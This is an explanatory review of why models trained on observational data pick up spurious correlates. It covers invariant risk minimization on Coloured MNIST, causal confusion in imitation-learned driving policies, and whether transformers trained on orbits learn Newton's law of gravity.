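| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM does what its objective asks here. In the pooled training data, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. Once the label is known, the two are independent. If they point to the same label, that label is therefore right with probability

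(0.75 × 0.85) / (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15) ≈ 0.94

If they conflict, the label that the colour indicates is right with probability

(0.25 × 0.85) / (0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.15) ≈ 0.65

So the best rule for the pooled data always predicts the label that colour indicates, and shape affects only the probability it assigns to that label. It is right on 85% of training images and 10% of test images. The network's training accuracy of 87.4% is higher than any general rule could reach, so it probably memorised some individual images as well.

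A better learner could have ignored the background in Waterbirds without losing accuracy, but on the pooled Coloured MNIST data it would rely on colour more consistently. This is because the core feature, digit shape, is noisier than colour, as in the unfavourable case that Ye and colleagues studied.

The environment labels supply the missing information, as a calculation with IRMv1 shows. The two class labels are coded as −1 and 1, and error is half the squared difference between output and label. A rule that uses colour alone fits the pooled data best if its outputs are ±0.7. The best outputs would be ±0.6 in the first environment and ±0.8 in the second, so the slopes of the error as the outputs are scaled up are 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.07 and 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.07. The penalty is λ times the sum of the squared slopes, or λ × 0.0098. A rule that uses shape alone has no penalty, because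 its best outputs are ±0.5 in both environments. Its total error over the two environments is higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.51. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for this shape rule than for this colour rule only if λ is above about 24.

### Too few environments

Two environments are enough to expose one unreliable feature, but photographs may contain many. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study data that mix invariant features with environmental ones, whose relation to the label varies across environments. They prove that when the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM's optimum is the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

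With too few training environments, a combination of unreliable features can look reliable. Suppose two equally noisy features average 2 and 1 for positive examples in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, with the signs reversed for negative examples. Each feature changes between environments, but their sum averages 3 for positive examples and −3 for negative examples in both, and the same classifier on the sum is best in both. The sum satisfies the invariance condition and improves predictions, so IRM will use it. If both features change sign in a third environment, the model will tend to predict the wrong class there.

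For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs typical of the training environments and all the features on any other input. When there are many environmental features, atypical inputs are so rare in training that they barely affect the penalty. In a sufficiently distant test environment, almost every input is atypical, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations are reversed there, it is wrong nearly every time. The proof also covers related objectives. It shows that a bad solution can score almost perfectly on these objectives, but it doesn't show that training will find such a solution.

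### A rule that passes the test without being invariant

IRMv1 has a separate problem because its penalty checks only the overall strength of the outputs. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so they could compute every solution. With the original percentages, a strict version of IRMv1, which requires every slope to be zero, learns the shape rule. They then made shape match the label 90% of the time, and colour 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. Shape now predicts the label better than colour does, but the strict version relies on colour even more than ERM does.

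| Rule | Output if shape and colour agree | Output if they conflict | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shape alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Strict IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

A positive output in this table favours the label that the shape indicates, and colour matches the label in 10% of test cases. The rule in the last row is too confident when the clues agree and not confident enough when they conflict. These two errors cancel in the slope however often colour matches the label, so adding more environments of the same kind cannot rule out this rule. The strict version selects it whenever colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in every training environment.

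All three rules pick the same label for every input, so in this example the harm is to the model's confidence, not its accuracy. The effect was also weaker in trained networks, where IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test error. The original IRM condition excludes the false solution because it allows any classifier on top of the features, not just a change of scale. However, Kamath and colleagues note that sampling noise makes every relation differ slightly between finite datasets, so an exact version of the condition would probably leave no useful predictor.

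### Ordinary training holds its own

Researchers also have to choose λ and other settings, such as the learning rate. As Kamath and colleagues point out, the IRM result on Coloured MNIST came from settings chosen partly for their accuracy in the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on the original IRM paper, measured how much such choices matter in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their benchmark, DomainBed, compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, holding out one environment at a time for testing. They trained 45,900 networks and gave every method the same number of attempts at finding good settings.

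| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured MNIST: ERM | Coloured MNIST: IRM | All seven datasets: ERM | All seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The Coloured MNIST figures average over all three choices of hidden environment, so they are not comparable with the 17.1% above. IRM has a large advantage only on this dataset, and only when the experimenter can use the test environment to choose the settings. This may be because, when the reversed environment is hidden, choosing settings by accuracy on held-back training images rejects the networks in which the penalty worked. By the earlier arithmetic, the colour rule scores 85% on those images and the shape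 rule scores 75%.

IRM has failed on other coloured digits too. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used the original IRM code and tried two ways of dividing the data into environments. IRM did no better than ERM with either, while a greyscale model worked perfectly.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strength partly to larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation (random changes to training images, such as cropping or recolouring), and they do not conclude that nothing can beat it. They also observe that in every DomainBed dataset except Coloured MNIST, a change of environment alters the images but probably not the correct relation between image and label. ERM is therefore less likely to fail on those datasets. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ERM to do well where one rule can predict perfectly in every environment. So DomainBed is strong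 evidence against IRM as a general improvement on ordinary training, but weaker evidence about its performance on the problem it was meant to solve.

### Later versions of the idea

Researchers have tried other penalties. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a method called REx, whose simpler form penalises differences in error between the environments:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ + β × variance of the Rₑ

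In Coloured MNIST, the colour rule is wrong on 20% of images in one training environment and 10% in the other, while the shape rule is wrong on 25% in both. A large β penalises differences in error between environments, so it favours shape even though the shape rule is wrong more often in both. The paper proves that equal errors can identify the causes of a target if the inputs include all of them, the environments come from interventions on the inputs, and the target is equally predictable for every input. If one environment is simply noisier than another, equal error is the wrong aim, and IRM does better.

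REx reached 68.7% accuracy on the Coloured MNIST test environment with settings chosen on the test set. With settings chosen on training environments, it matched ERM on four DomainBed datasets, scoring 52.1% on Coloured MNIST. It did better in simulated robot control, where *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that it outperformed both ERM and IRM on two tasks with added spurious features, using settings chosen on a third.

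*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes another condition and compares methods by their test loss, where lower is better. On one version of Coloured MNIST, the new method scored 0.64, IRM 0.69 and an ideal reference model 0.58. A model that gave both labels equal probability for every image would also score 0.69. On a second version, the new method scored 0.29, IRM 0.47 and the reference model 0.24.

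Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, still recommends IRM as a remedy for distribution shift, and a related constraint for the reward models that score language models' outputs. Fokoué argues that IRM recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough. That argument applies to the ideal objective, but the paper's practical remedy is the IRMv1 penalty, to which the counterexample of Kamath and colleagues applies. Pasting objects onto random scenes, as Zaazou and Thomas did, needs no environment labels, but somebody must know in advance which feature should not matter. IRM's appeal was that it might identify that feature from the data.

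### Why an invariant relation need not be causal

A step in Fokoué's proof assumes that any feature with an invariant relation to the target causes the target. Coloured MNIST is a counterexample. Arjovsky and colleagues start with a digit and derive the label from it. Kamath and colleagues draw the label first and then a shape that matches it 75% of the time, and they note that the two procedures are equivalent. Both produce the same data, so any method that uses only the data will learn the same rule from either.

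The procedures differ under intervention. If someone sets the shape to an 8, the label in the first procedure will be 1 with probability 0.75, because it depends on the shape. In the second, the label is generated before the shape, so the probability remains 0.5. Knowing that shape is invariant is therefore enough to predict labels but not to change them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also notes that invariant prediction can use non-causal relations, while choosing between interventions requires a causal model. IRM compares co-occurrences across environments, which gives it more evidence than pooled data would, but it does not represent which variable influences which.

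Even for ordinary handwriting, the causal direction between image and label depends on what the label means. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two students about this. One recalls the view that the pixels are an effect of the digit the writer had in mind. The other replies that the label is an effect of the pixels, because an annotator looked at them to choose it. Both can be right, since the writer's intention and the annotator's judgement are different targets. Some invariant laws have no obvious causal direction. The ideal gas law, for example, relates pressure, volume and temperature in every experiment without specifying which is the cause.

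Colour is an effect of the label in Coloured MNIST, but it is unreliable because its agreement with the label changes between environments. If it matched the label 90% of the time everywhere, it would be an invariant predictor and a better one than shape. Effects do carry an additional risk, because the probability of the target given an effect depends on how common the target is. Sun affects ice cream sales in the same way in both towns, but the chance of sun given a sale is 96% in the sunny town and only 40% in the grey one.

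Causes can also fail the test. In a third town, the ice-cream shop might be a long walk from the beach, so that sun raises the probability of buying ice cream from 0.1 to only 0.3. Sun still causes sales there, but no combination of sun and shorts predicts them equally well in all three towns, so invariant causal prediction would reject every combination. An investigator who thought to record the distance to the shop could restore an invariant relation.

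## Imitating a driver from recordings, and what passive data can teach

Unlike an image classifier, an agent influences what it observes next, so its own actions can break a correlation that held throughout training. Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to train a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. It is ERM on recordings of an expert, with the expert's observations as inputs and actions as labels.

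*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a well-known example in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, which happens only when it is already braking.

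### Why more information can make driving worse

Suppose a camera records ten frames a second, and in one minute the driver brakes once, for three seconds. The brake indicator light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. A rule that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it makes two errors in 600 frames. A rule based on the road that is wrong in 1% of frames makes six. ERM therefore favours the rule based on the light, which would also do better in a test on further recordings of the same driver.

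On the road, the policy's own actions control the light. The car sets off with the light off, so the policy does not brake, and the light stays off. In the recordings, the probability of braking given that the light is on is 29/30, or about 0.97. Under do(light on), it is only 0.05, the share of all frames in which the driver brakes, because switching on the light does not make anyone brake. The light helps predict the driver's braking, but a policy that predicts the driver more accurately does not necessarily drive better.

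To test this, de Haan and colleagues gave cloned policies the expert's previous action as an extra input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or never matched them. In Pong, the policy given the number predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse.

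Wang and colleagues compared policies for driving in the video game GTA V. Policies that received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than policies without them (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99), but when driving they covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. Overfitting would not explain this, because it would have made the predictions on held-out recordings worse.

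### Finding the causes by acting

Any subset of the inputs might contain the causes of the expert's actions, so n inputs give 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act as a policy for all of them:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of inputs, and G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs count as causes. Multiplying the two lists item by item (⊙) sets the other inputs to zero. Training used a random G for each example, so the network learned to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs.

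The agent cannot select the right graph G from the recordings, since a policy that uses the brake light fits them best. It therefore picks a candidate graph, runs the corresponding policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and the agent uses these estimates to pick promising graphs more often. With 30 inputs there are about a billion possible graphs, but the regression has to estimate only 30 weights and a constant.

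In the two control tasks, this method found the true causes and left out the previous action after tens of episodes. For the Atari games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, the method performed as well as policies that used the same compression but were never given the previous action. It also improved play in Enduro. A variant that queried the expert in disputed situations helped in the control tasks but failed on Atari.

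The method works best if each input carries either a cause or a correlate. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three inputs of one control task, the reward fell from −137 to −145. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that a later search over causal graphs had a larger effect, raising the success rate under distribution shift from 0.23 to 0.88 on a robot task with misleading objects in view.

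### The copycat problem

Two successive video frames often reveal what the expert just did, so a policy can infer this even without seeing a brake light. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car waiting at a red light that turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action correctly predicts every action in the recording except the driver setting off, so on the road it would never start moving. They expect this copycat problem wherever an expert's actions change slowly and the imitator can recover past actions from its observations.

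The evidence comes from six simulated robots. For each one, a small network learned to predict the next action from the previous nine. If cloned policies copy past actions, their actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were for all six robots. The squared error in predicting the cloned policy's actions was about a third of that for the expert's with a running animal, and about a fortieth with a humanoid. More predictable policies also tended to earn less reward, and some cloned policies for the running animal never started to move.

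Wen and colleagues' remedy adds a second network, trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features. The policy is trained to make those predictions less accurate. The second network also receives the correct next action, so training doesn't reward the policy for discarding information that the two actions share. This improved performance without any interaction with the environment, but the designers had to know in advance that the previous action was the misleading variable.

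More recent methods get that kind of knowledge from the expert. For *GABRIL* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and trained networks to focus on the same parts of the screen. Across 15 games, the average score was 13.0% higher than with plain cloning, and 27.1% higher when the previous action appeared on the screen. Gaze helps a network ignore a misleading object, but the researchers note that their method does not address copying over time.

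In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) let a teacher put markers on the relevant objects and explain the task in words. Here too, a person supplies information that the recorded actions leave out. Without it, if a bowl always stands beside the cup during the demonstrations, a robot might learn to reach for a spot next to the bowl instead of for the cup.

### Whether scale is enough

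Larger models and datasets might make such help unnecessary. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, first tested small networks on a version of the brake-light problem. The inputs were an obstacle, the brake light from the previous frame and three random distractors. The measure of success was

c = log P(brake | obstacle, no light) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light)

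which is high if the policy responds to the obstacle and not to the light. Every network with a nonlinear layer approached the right rule, and deeper ones got there faster. A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule could solve the task. The obstacle was always visible, however, and predicted braking perfectly, so the rule with the lowest training error was also the causal one. The experiment therefore shows how quickly networks find a cause that the data identify, which is an easier problem than learning with the cause hidden.

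The main experiment used about 7,000 hours of recordings of people playing video games and models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues replaced some frames with frames from other scenes, left the record of past actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Larger models and larger datasets generally made the predictions depend more on the images, except when data were very scarce. This is good evidence that scale reduces the copying of past actions, but it does not show that the models use the right parts of the image.

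More data does not always produce better driving or play. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports that a larger dataset from the same distribution can slightly reduce a cloned policy's performance, even when the policy has half a billion parameters. Reliance on the car's own state also remains a concern in driving research. *CausalVAD* (2026) treats a car's measured speed as a shortcut and tests how much a driving system depends on it by adding noise to the measurement.

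There is also a general argument that scale cannot be enough for any model that learns only from a fixed dataset:

1. ERM uses any correlate that lowers its error.
2. No dataset records every cause of what it contains. If a cause is missing, its correlates carry information about it, and using them lowers the error.
3. How well such a correlate predicts depends on how common the hidden cause is. As in the example of shorts and ice cream, a model without environment labels then learns an average over environments, which more data cannot correct.
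4. People then use the model to make decisions, and its actions create situations in which the old correlations fail.

If all four steps hold, the model will be unreliable outside its training distribution no matter how much data its developers add, unless a later stage of training fixes the problem.

According to the theory in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cloning can match an expert when there are no unobserved confounders (hidden common causes), but there is no such guarantee when there are. For example, if a driver brakes on hearing a siren and the camera doesn't record sound, the recording shows no reason for braking.

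### Three replies

A network may be able to infer the hidden cause from the rest of its input. For example, it can infer that a day was sunny if the input also mentions sunscreen, parasols and crowded beaches. Similarly, a few paragraphs of text often reveal what kind of website they came from, which is nearly as good as an environment label. This weakens the third step for models with rich inputs, because they can make different predictions in different environments.

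But a model can infer a variable without knowing what that variable causes. Gregor Mendel inferred that hereditary factors existed long before anyone could observe them, but he did so by experiment, crossing plants himself. Even unlimited text may fail to single out one model. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024) points out that two language models can assign the same likelihood to all the data and still differ if some sequences have no chance of occurring in it. The models can then disagree about those sequences, which may appear after a distribution shift.

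Another reply is based on compression. As a model with limited capacity has to account for more facts, keeping a separate shortcut for each dataset uses up a lot of that capacity, while one correct causal structure explains many facts at once. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that larger game-playing models rely less on past actions. But a model can keep a shortcut alongside the correct structure, as Qiu and colleagues' small networks did.

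The reply with the best experimental support is that recorded data can include the results of interventions, even if the learner did not carry them out. Text contains reports of clinical trials and other experiments, corrections of mistaken causal claims, and accounts of engineers changing one setting at a time to find a fault.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an agent can learn how to experiment by watching an expert. Each episode had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. The expert intervened on each variable in turn and observed the effects. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The agent learned only by imitating the expert's recorded actions.

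In the training graphs, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the test graphs it was the strongest influence on E. An agent that had only memorised which variables affect which would not choose D to raise E. The cloned agent, which could now run its own experiments, earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations between the variables.

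In a further test with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to experiment on those five and ignore the rest, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

The agent had learned a procedure for finding causes, and it got the facts about each new graph from its own interventions. Follow-up tests confirmed that it had to intervene at test time to succeed. The design also avoids the brake-light problem, because the imitator can see the experimental results that the expert's final choice depends on.

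Verbal explanations let the agents learn more. In another task, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the agents couldn't tell from the recordings which property mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate the expert and also to predict sentences about one property, which was shape for some agents and another property for others. When different objects were later unique in colour, shape and texture, each agent tended to choose the one that was unique in the property its sentences had described.

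Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The model had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could still identify the third, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers selected examples that worked well on the two familiar properties, so the prompts were not typical. Their causal graphs were also small and had no feedback loops.

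Chinchilla is far weaker than current language models, but later models are a less clear test of passive learning because developers usually train them further by reinforcement learning. Their success may partly reflect what they learned by acting. Carro and colleagues' results with useless treatments also suggest that training on text about controlled trials doesn't guarantee good causal judgement.

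### Which premises have held up

The claim that models trained by empirical risk minimization use whatever correlates lower their error has held up well, both for driving models trained by imitation and for image classifiers. So has the claim that an agent's own actions can break those correlations. The mathematics of hidden causes is also sound, but it applies to a fixed set of inputs and is less informative about a model whose context reveals most of what an environment label would.

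The unstated premise that a fixed dataset contains only observations has fared worst. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned from a fixed dataset without environment labels and could still work out causal links that were absent from it, though they needed recordings of good experiments and a chance to run their own. Acting therefore exposes the shortcuts of a model trained from recordings and also produces the evidence needed to correct them.

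Whether a model stops relying on misleading features in practice depends on later training, and the evidence is mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues already knew which feature was misleading when they retrained their image classifier, but De Haan and colleagues' agents needed a reward signal to identify the misleading features. A driving model that learns from its own mistakes needs a safe place to make them, which recordings can't provide.

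## A transformer that predicts orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that pulls each planet towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. For a planet left alone, both descriptions give the same forecasts. If something pushes the planet, its old ellipse no longer predicts its path, but the law of force still does. A model that learns only from undisturbed orbits could rely on either description. Because the model never acts on the planets, its ordinary use would not reveal which one it relies on.

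Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. They simulated ten million solar systems, recorded each as a sequence of positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new systems, its R², the share of variation it predicts, was above 0.9999. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

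### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to output forces. For our solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points on the planets' orbits, and the model predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems with one planet each. To see what law these predictions implied, they ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on each of five samples of the predictions. In the table, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between the bodies.

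| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when there is no simple law, so the table is better evidence that the model's predictions follow no simple law than that the model contains five different laws. The procedure did recover Newton's formula in every sample when Vafa and colleagues applied it to a nearest-neighbour method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

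That method had an advantage, because a light planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path. The transformer could not infer this mass from positions and had to learn it from two labelled points in each test system. Vafa and colleagues largely addressed this objection by training another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their masses can be inferred from their paths. The implied law was m₁/eʳ, which correctly weakens with distance but is still wrong.

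### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that a model of gravity should help to predict. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It starts from a postulated state, the set of facts that determines what can happen next. For a planet and a star, the state consists of their relative position, relative velocity and masses. The probe then has four steps:

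1. Generate many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state, using a different rule for each dataset.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset.
3. Run every copy on the same new inputs.
4. Compare the outputs for pairs of inputs in the same state and for pairs in different states.

If the model extrapolates from the state, each copy should treat inputs in the same state alike, whatever rule generated its labels. Across many copies, inputs in different states should often receive different outputs. When the labels are 0 or 1, two scores measure this:

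R-IB = P(same output | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same output | different states)

Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line, and each input is a list of moves. The postulated state is the counter's current position. Four small datasets label positions 2 and 3 in the four possible ways, and the copies fine-tuned on them give these outputs for four new inputs:

| Labels in the dataset | Right (position 2) | Right, stay (position 2) | Right, right (position 3) | Right, right, stay (position 3) |
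|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 is 0, 3 is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 is 0, 3 is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 is 1, 3 is 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 is 1, 3 is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has two pairs of inputs in the same position, which makes eight comparisons. The outputs agree in six of them, so R-IB is 0.75. Each row also has four pairs in different positions, and the outputs agree in 12 of those 16, so D-IB is 0.25. A model that followed position exactly would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because two different positions have the same label half the time. A model that gave every input the same output would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0, so the probe needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

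For orbits, the labels were continuous quantities computed from the state. The probe compared the transformer with a reference model that received the state directly. The transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in similar states. The result was the same for pairs of bodies with similar masses, even when the labelled points came from the test orbits.

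### Grouping by legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to longer lists of moves along a line and to the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of tiles. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move, and their top predictions were legal at least 99% of the time in both settings. But the transformer's rescaled R-IB and D-IB were 0.48 and 0.68 on a line with five positions, and 0.70 and 0.62 in Othello.

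The networks seemed to group states by which moves were legal next. On the five-position line, the three middle positions allow the same moves, and many different Othello boards also share the same legal moves. For pairs of different boards, the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 if the legal moves were the same and 0.63 if they differed. All five kinds of network showed this difference in both settings. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, its boards often had wrong tiles but the right legal moves.

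A covariational account predicts this grouping, since a learner that predicts only the next move gets no immediate benefit from distinguishing boards that allow the same moves. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced the training signal in an Othello transformer and found that the model represents squares better when they affect the next legal move. The other squares still receive some signal, because they matter for later moves and because the network uses the same parameters at every point in the game.

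A network can therefore score low on the probe and still contain useful information about the board. In Othello, a transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, no worse than the pretrained one. Yet pretraining raised accuracy from 75% to 96% on judging which colour had more tiles.

A network that groups locations by their legal moves can also have an accurate map. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained a transformer on random taxi routes through Manhattan and judged from its errors that its map was incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, could identify 99.6% of intersections from that network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. Replacing the internal code for one intersection with that of another usually changed the next turn to suit the new location. Intersections with the same legal turns had similar codes, which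 made many errors about location harmless. Strengthening the code for the correct location raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, so many of the failures came from losing track of position on a good map. The training data apparently matter a great deal, however, because Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections that reliably in a network trained on shortest routes.

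### From ellipses to forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit model's failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like words in a vocabulary. Each bin began with its own random vector, so the model had to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the learned vectors with an R² of about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit became four blurred clusters. These errors matter because a model needs accurate distances to compute an inverse-square force accurately.

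They examined the problem further with points oscillating along a line. If V is the number of bins and D is the number of positions in the training data, the map's shortfall from perfection was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data cuts it by a little more than half. With 7,000 bins, the shortfall shrinks much more slowly as data increases.

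Continuous coordinates preserve the order of positions automatically, but they let small errors accumulate when the model forecasts from its own earlier forecasts, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the model much more robust. With the best noise level, continuous models predicted better than binned ones at every amount of data Liu and colleagues tried.

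These models still did not represent gravity precisely. With 100 past positions available, their internal activity encoded the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. Restricting the model to the two most recent positions reversed this:

| Positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

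The reason for choosing two positions comes from Newtonian mechanics. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model with only these two positions can supply everything on the right except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. To predict well, it has to compute something equivalent to the force.

A model with 100 positions could use the same formula, but fitting an ellipse to many positions works better when the inputs are noisy, because it averages out much of the noise. At the best noise level, 0.1 per coordinate, a velocity estimated from two successive positions 0.2 time units apart would be wrong by about 0.7 in each direction, when a typical orbital speed in these units is about 1. The models with longer windows did make better forecasts.

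Prediction accuracy therefore did not show which regularity a model had learned, and choosing the model with the lowest error would have favoured the geometric summary over the mechanism. The length of the window, an inductive bias that the designers imposed, determined which of the two a model learned. This bias differs from the simplicity bias of image classifiers because it removes information that the geometric solution needs.

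The short-window result is narrower than the phrase "learned Newton's law" suggests. Liu and colleagues used the same central mass in every simulated system, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The probe scores are strong evidence that the model computes the force from position, but they do not establish that it could adjust to a heavier star. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model of the mechanism would generalise much further than a curve-fitter.

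### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the apparent failure to learn gravity on the test rather than the training. In their replication of the orbit experiment, a linear probe on the unaltered model predicted the force on unfamiliar systems with a correlation of 0.91. After they fine-tuned the whole model, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had made speed and distance, but not mass, harder to read from the network's activity. A formula fitted to the probe's output contained a 1/r² term, along with terms that are not in Newton's law.

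Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It fits the five samples less well, because Vafa and colleagues report drawing the masses of those stars from a range. The probe's average error was about 25%, so the unaltered model contained only an approximation of the force. Even so, the result makes failed fine-tuning weaker evidence that a model hasn't learned the physics.

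Conversely, a network may not use what a successful probe finds, as with the bird classifiers. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum and could read the energy perfectly from its activity. When they replaced the energy component with its value from another state, the prediction barely changed. In a separate task with a misleading shortcut, they could read the relevant quantity perfectly in all twelve networks, but six failed when the shortcut stopped working. A measure of whether each network used the quantity correlated at 0.97 with the network's accuracy on the shifted data. These results are a reason for caution about the probes of both Liu and Internò, though less so for the two-position model, which needs the acceleration to make its forecast.

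More recent work supports the view that design matters, but the improvement is partial. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) used a transformer of about the same size, also with 7,000 bins, and fine-tuned it on 25 force labels per orbit. They scored how accurately the model predicted the direction of forces, where 1 is perfect. The ordinary model scored 0.34. A model that used positions relative to the star and learned how each body's representation changes over time scored 0.54, although this comparison rests on one pretraining run of each. Training a model to predict angular momentum as well as position lowered its forecast error in all five pairs of runs. But in one comparison, a change that made predicted orbits conserve angular momentum better also more than doubled the error in position.

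### From small transformers to general models

A transformer trained only on coordinates has to infer the law of gravity from them, but a general language model's training text describes the law many times. Vafa and colleagues tested whether three general models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, apply it when a problem calls for it. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, then asked for the missing values. The prompt described the orbit but did not say that the values were forces. A model could have solved the task by identifying them as forces, because force times squared distance is constant along an orbit. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law for any of the three models.

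That test used only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three it covered. It is evidence that a model can know a law and fail to apply it, but not that current models would fail. General models also don't share the orbit transformer's specific handicap of having to learn the order of its coordinate tokens from orbits alone.

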